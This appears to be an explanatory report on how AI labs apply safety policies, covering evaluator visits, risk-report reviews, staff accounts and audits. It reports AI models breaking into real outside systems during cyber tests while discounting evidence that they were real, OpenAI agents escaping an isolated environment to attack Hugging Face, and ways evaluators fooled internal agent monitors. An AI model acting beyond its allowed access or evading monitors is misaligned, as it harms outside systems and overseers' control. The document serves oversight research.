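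Anthropic had a related problem. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems were real. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic temporarily paused some training as well.

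A misconfigured connection is a missing control. Four incidents may mean that the same mistake went unnoticed several times. Calling this normalization would require evidence that Anthropic's staff had seen such connections before and stopped worrying about them. Checking that a test environment is offline before each run would address the mistake Anthropic described. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that it had isolated and tested, so OpenAI also needed people who would recognise the early signs and had the authority to stop the test.

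## What outside reviewers and staff who spoke out report

Anthropic discovered the fourth of its break-ins while preparing material for an outside review. Its staff had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, which the company announced on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, they noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a break-in from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A company may check its work more thoroughly when a knowledgeable outsider is about to read it, just as the Chinese blasters took more care when the police were on site.

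Reviewers with inside access and staff who speak out come closest to observing how a lab applies its rules. The reviewers need the company's permission, and so far they have mostly examined software and documents. The staff were there for the decisions, but those who speak publicly often left unhappy.

### Employee-like access

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through the same kind of API that customers use. This can show what a model can do, but not how the company uses or monitors it internally. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who assess the same risks. They could send test activity through the live monitoring system, interview the people who built it, sit in on meetings and read incident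 logs. A company that refused a request would have to give a reason.

Nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses already have inspectors on site. Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators at AI companies start with the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the limits on what those agents can access, and whether the models behave as intended. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether the monitors cover an agent's activity, whether they detect harm, and whether anyone acts on the warning in time.

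No one can answer these questions from a policy, because the answers depend on small engineering decisions. Anthropic, for example, has acknowledged that it sometimes updates the filters in its monitoring system without measuring whether they miss more real problems afterwards. It also hasn't extensively evaluated the stages at which software summarises the warnings and people review them. An engineer could weaken the safeguard in an afternoon without knowing it, and the policy's statement that the company monitors its agents would still be accurate.

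Companies have some reason to hesitate about working with outside evaluators, who might overhear trade secrets or find something embarrassing, and whom employees have to spend time helping. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before they can work for a competitor. They are less sympathetic about embarrassment, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. They concede that as long as assessments are voluntary, companies that agree to them take legal and reputational risks that others avoid.

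Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work with nearly the same access as its own risk team. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports in the Japanese *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that Anthropic gave them desks and company computers and can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

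### What the first visits covered

In the first embedded assessment, which was much smaller, one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitoring also covered only agents that ran through Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and a bug made it miss the helper agents that other agents start. Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors even when the employee had warned them about the attack.

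These look more like ordinary engineering faults than decisions to relax a rule. Someone builds a monitor for the most common tool, then colleagues start using other tools, and the monitor covers less of their work.

METR's account of the pilot doesn't mention any test of what happened after a monitor raised an alarm. That stage relies most on human judgement, and OpenAI's response failed there in June, before the Hugging Face attack.

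METR and Redwood Research also sent people to OpenAI that summer. Wijk and colleagues spent six days investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but could not question the model involved. In a separate three-week exercise, Rein and Kaufman found that the monitors had covered less of the agents' activity than OpenAI's public statements suggested (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

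### Agreeing with the verdict but not the argument

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its risks are low. The longest argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is about misalignment and has eight claims. Some are about ability, such as the claim that the models probably have no strong capabilities that they hide from testers. In others, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, or that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved.

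Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

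This agreement offers limited reassurance because METR's conclusion applies to the models it reviewed and may not hold for the next ones. Good behavior and close monitoring by the company may also keep a more capable successor safe, but if a model is safe because it can't do much damage, each improvement reduces the safety margin.

METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but faulted parts of the argument. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. If reviewers keep criticising a company's argument but accepting its conclusion, managers may come to treat the criticism as a normal part of a launch. Comparing each set of criticisms with the next report would show whether Anthropic had fixed the problems.

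### A factor of just under two

The RSP's AI research threshold refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so it matters how much AI has already sped up Anthropic's work. The public version of the August report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate there was slightly below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

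This closely resembles the invented case of the model that scored 48%. The result fell just short of a threshold, and the public document recorded that it was below. Anthropic's statement was accurate as a best estimate, but someone who read only the public version would not have known that the company thought the estimate might be wrong.

On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone could not have reached the second conclusion with much confidence.

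### What the companies could remove

For the October review of the misalignment argument, METR's researchers read only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing. The researchers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

The November reviewers saw far more internal data, which gave METR better grounds for its conclusions, but outsiders had less evidence to check them against. METR disclosed in a companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material, and it published a table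 of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Some of these redactions may be justified, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the danger the review was about. Charnock and colleagues would let companies redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. But someone has to decide which findings are sensitive, and a fact about the speed of research can easily be both sensitive and unfavourable.

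In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR also proposed the idea of frontier safety frameworks, so it has some stake in their success.

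METR's published reviews are a partial answer. METR called Anthropic's argument inadequate in a review that Anthropic had the power to block. But a veto can keep outsiders from seeing a harsher review, so the published ones may not be representative. Gyges is also right that METR has less authority than the police at the blasting sites, who could halt work, because METR can only advise and publish.

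### Short visits compared with fieldwork

Barley watched his two hospitals for most of a year, and the researchers at Eastern University followed its safety system for six years. The visits to Anthropic and OpenAI lasted between six days and three weeks, which is long enough to find a gap in a monitoring system but too short to see the interpretation of a rule change. If a team has gradually narrowed what it counts as a "significant" update over four launches, a reviewer who visits during the fourth will see only the current interpretation, and staff may sincerely say the rule has always meant that.

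Rein and Kaufman interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers, mainly to learn how much activity the monitors covered and whether an agent could disable them. An ethnographer would also have asked who decided to leave some activity out, what it would have taken to include it, and whether anyone objected.

METR's continuing presence at Anthropic might eventually provide some of this. Six people who stay through several launches could compare how staff interpret the same clause at each one, if they take notes on decisions as well as models. Charnock and colleagues also expect that employees will informally tell on-site evaluators things they haven't told their managers. Until now, outsiders have mostly heard such things from people who resigned.

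### What former OpenAI staff said in 2024

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. His complaint illustrates Giddens's point that a rule has little effect if nobody has the resources to carry it out.

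Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed that it had run the test before the board's review.

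William Saunders, another former researcher, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around the access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced models.

Staff who had tested GPT-4o told *The Washington Post* that OpenAI had squeezed the tests under its new Preparedness Framework into about a week and had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

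Kokotajlo's account of the Bing test is the strongest of these because it describes a specific event that the company involved later confirmed. It shows that a release bypassed a safety review at least once. Leike's remark is a judgement about priorities, and a colleague with a different job might have disagreed in good faith. Saunders knew about the weaknesses firsthand, but not necessarily about every measure that might have caught a thief. All three described OpenAI before it adopted its current framework in April 2025, so their statements are now mostly useful as history.

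Agreement among staff who resign and speak out is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose ten people on a safety team of 100 think the rules are slipping, and five of them resign and say so while everyone else stays silent. Outsiders would hear five critical accounts. They would hear the same number if 60 people were worried but only five could afford to leave. These accounts can reveal what went wrong, but not how many colleagues agreed.

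People who stay have their own reasons to be selective about what they say, as Karnofsky's account of Anthropic showed. People who left could also face financial pressure to stay quiet. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and Kokotajlo refused even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned these agreements in May 2024 after they became public.

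### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information was involved.

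The three gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

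Both sides could be partly right. Rules about sensitive information are as open to interpretation as rules about dangerous models, especially when a company invites investigators in and asks its staff to help them. A researcher could share something that he honestly thought his instructions allowed and his manager honestly considered a leak. To judge whether OpenAI treated the three fairly, we would need to know what its policy said about METR, what they shared, and how the company had treated employees who shared similar details for commercial reasons. OpenAI could publish at least the policy without revealing secrets.

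The researchers also feared that OpenAI's account of the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen even if the company was right about the breach, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. The easiest precaution is to say less to outsiders.

Greater caution among staff would be a particular problem for embedded evaluators, who rely on staff to tell them where to look. The dismissals didn't stop METR from publishing Rein and Kaufman's findings on 22 October, but the interviews had ended in August. METR could look for an effect by recording how often OpenAI employees decline an interview or ask to have a lawyer present, and comparing this with the summer. There is currently no public evidence on whether staff have become more cautious.

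### Reporting a broken rule from inside

Employees who don't want to resign or go to the press can use formal channels. In version 2.2 of its RSP, Anthropic promised to let staff report possible noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was to tell the board about serious cases and general trends. It also promised a policy that would protect those staff from retaliation and send reports about the officer's own conduct to the board. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets any employee raise concerns about how the company applies it. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for staff who work on catastrophic risk, and protects those staff from retaliation.

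There is very little public evidence that anyone uses these channels. Anthropic disclosed four lapses in October 2024 without saying whether an employee had reported any of them. Neither company appears to publish how many reports it receives, how many it upholds, or what it changes as a result. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish anonymised information about reports, but only about those that reach the state.

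A count of staff reports alone would be as hard to interpret as NASA's falling number of anomaly reports. Five reports a year at an AI company could mean that staff rarely break the rules or that they rarely trust the reporting channel. It would help to know how many reports led to a delayed launch or a new test, and whether the people who made them still worked there a year later.

These channels also work best for violations that are easy to recognise. An evaluator who learns that a team skipped a required test knows what to report. But if a rule requires tests only for "significant" updates, and everyone on the team has come to believe that a certain kind of update isn't significant, skipping the tests doesn't look like noncompliance and nobody sees anything to report. An outsider with the original text might notice that the team's interpretation differs from it.

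### Regular audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed that independent auditors regularly check whether AI companies' claims about safety and security are true and whether their practices meet the relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, and auditors could read governance records and interview staff. This matters for rules that depend on interpretation because staff can follow a procedure that no longer does what it was meant to do, as happened at NASA.

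Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more internal evidence, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception, but neither the third level nor the fourth is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

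Because AI systems change quickly, a finding would expire when its assumptions stopped being true. Auditors would periodically study things that change slowly, such as safety culture, return after a major release or incident, and use software to watch for changes in between. For example, if a company declared its monitoring complete in March and its engineers adopted a new tool in April, the finding would lapse until someone checked the tool.

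Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to inspect the auditors. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that might do these audits, including METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit if companies adopt the proposal, though they also know better than most people what companies currently refuse to show them.

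Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models.

Evaluating a model reveals little about how staff apply a safety policy. The Illinois audits could reveal more, but only if auditors ask how a company arrived at its interpretation of a vague phrase instead of accepting that interpretation.
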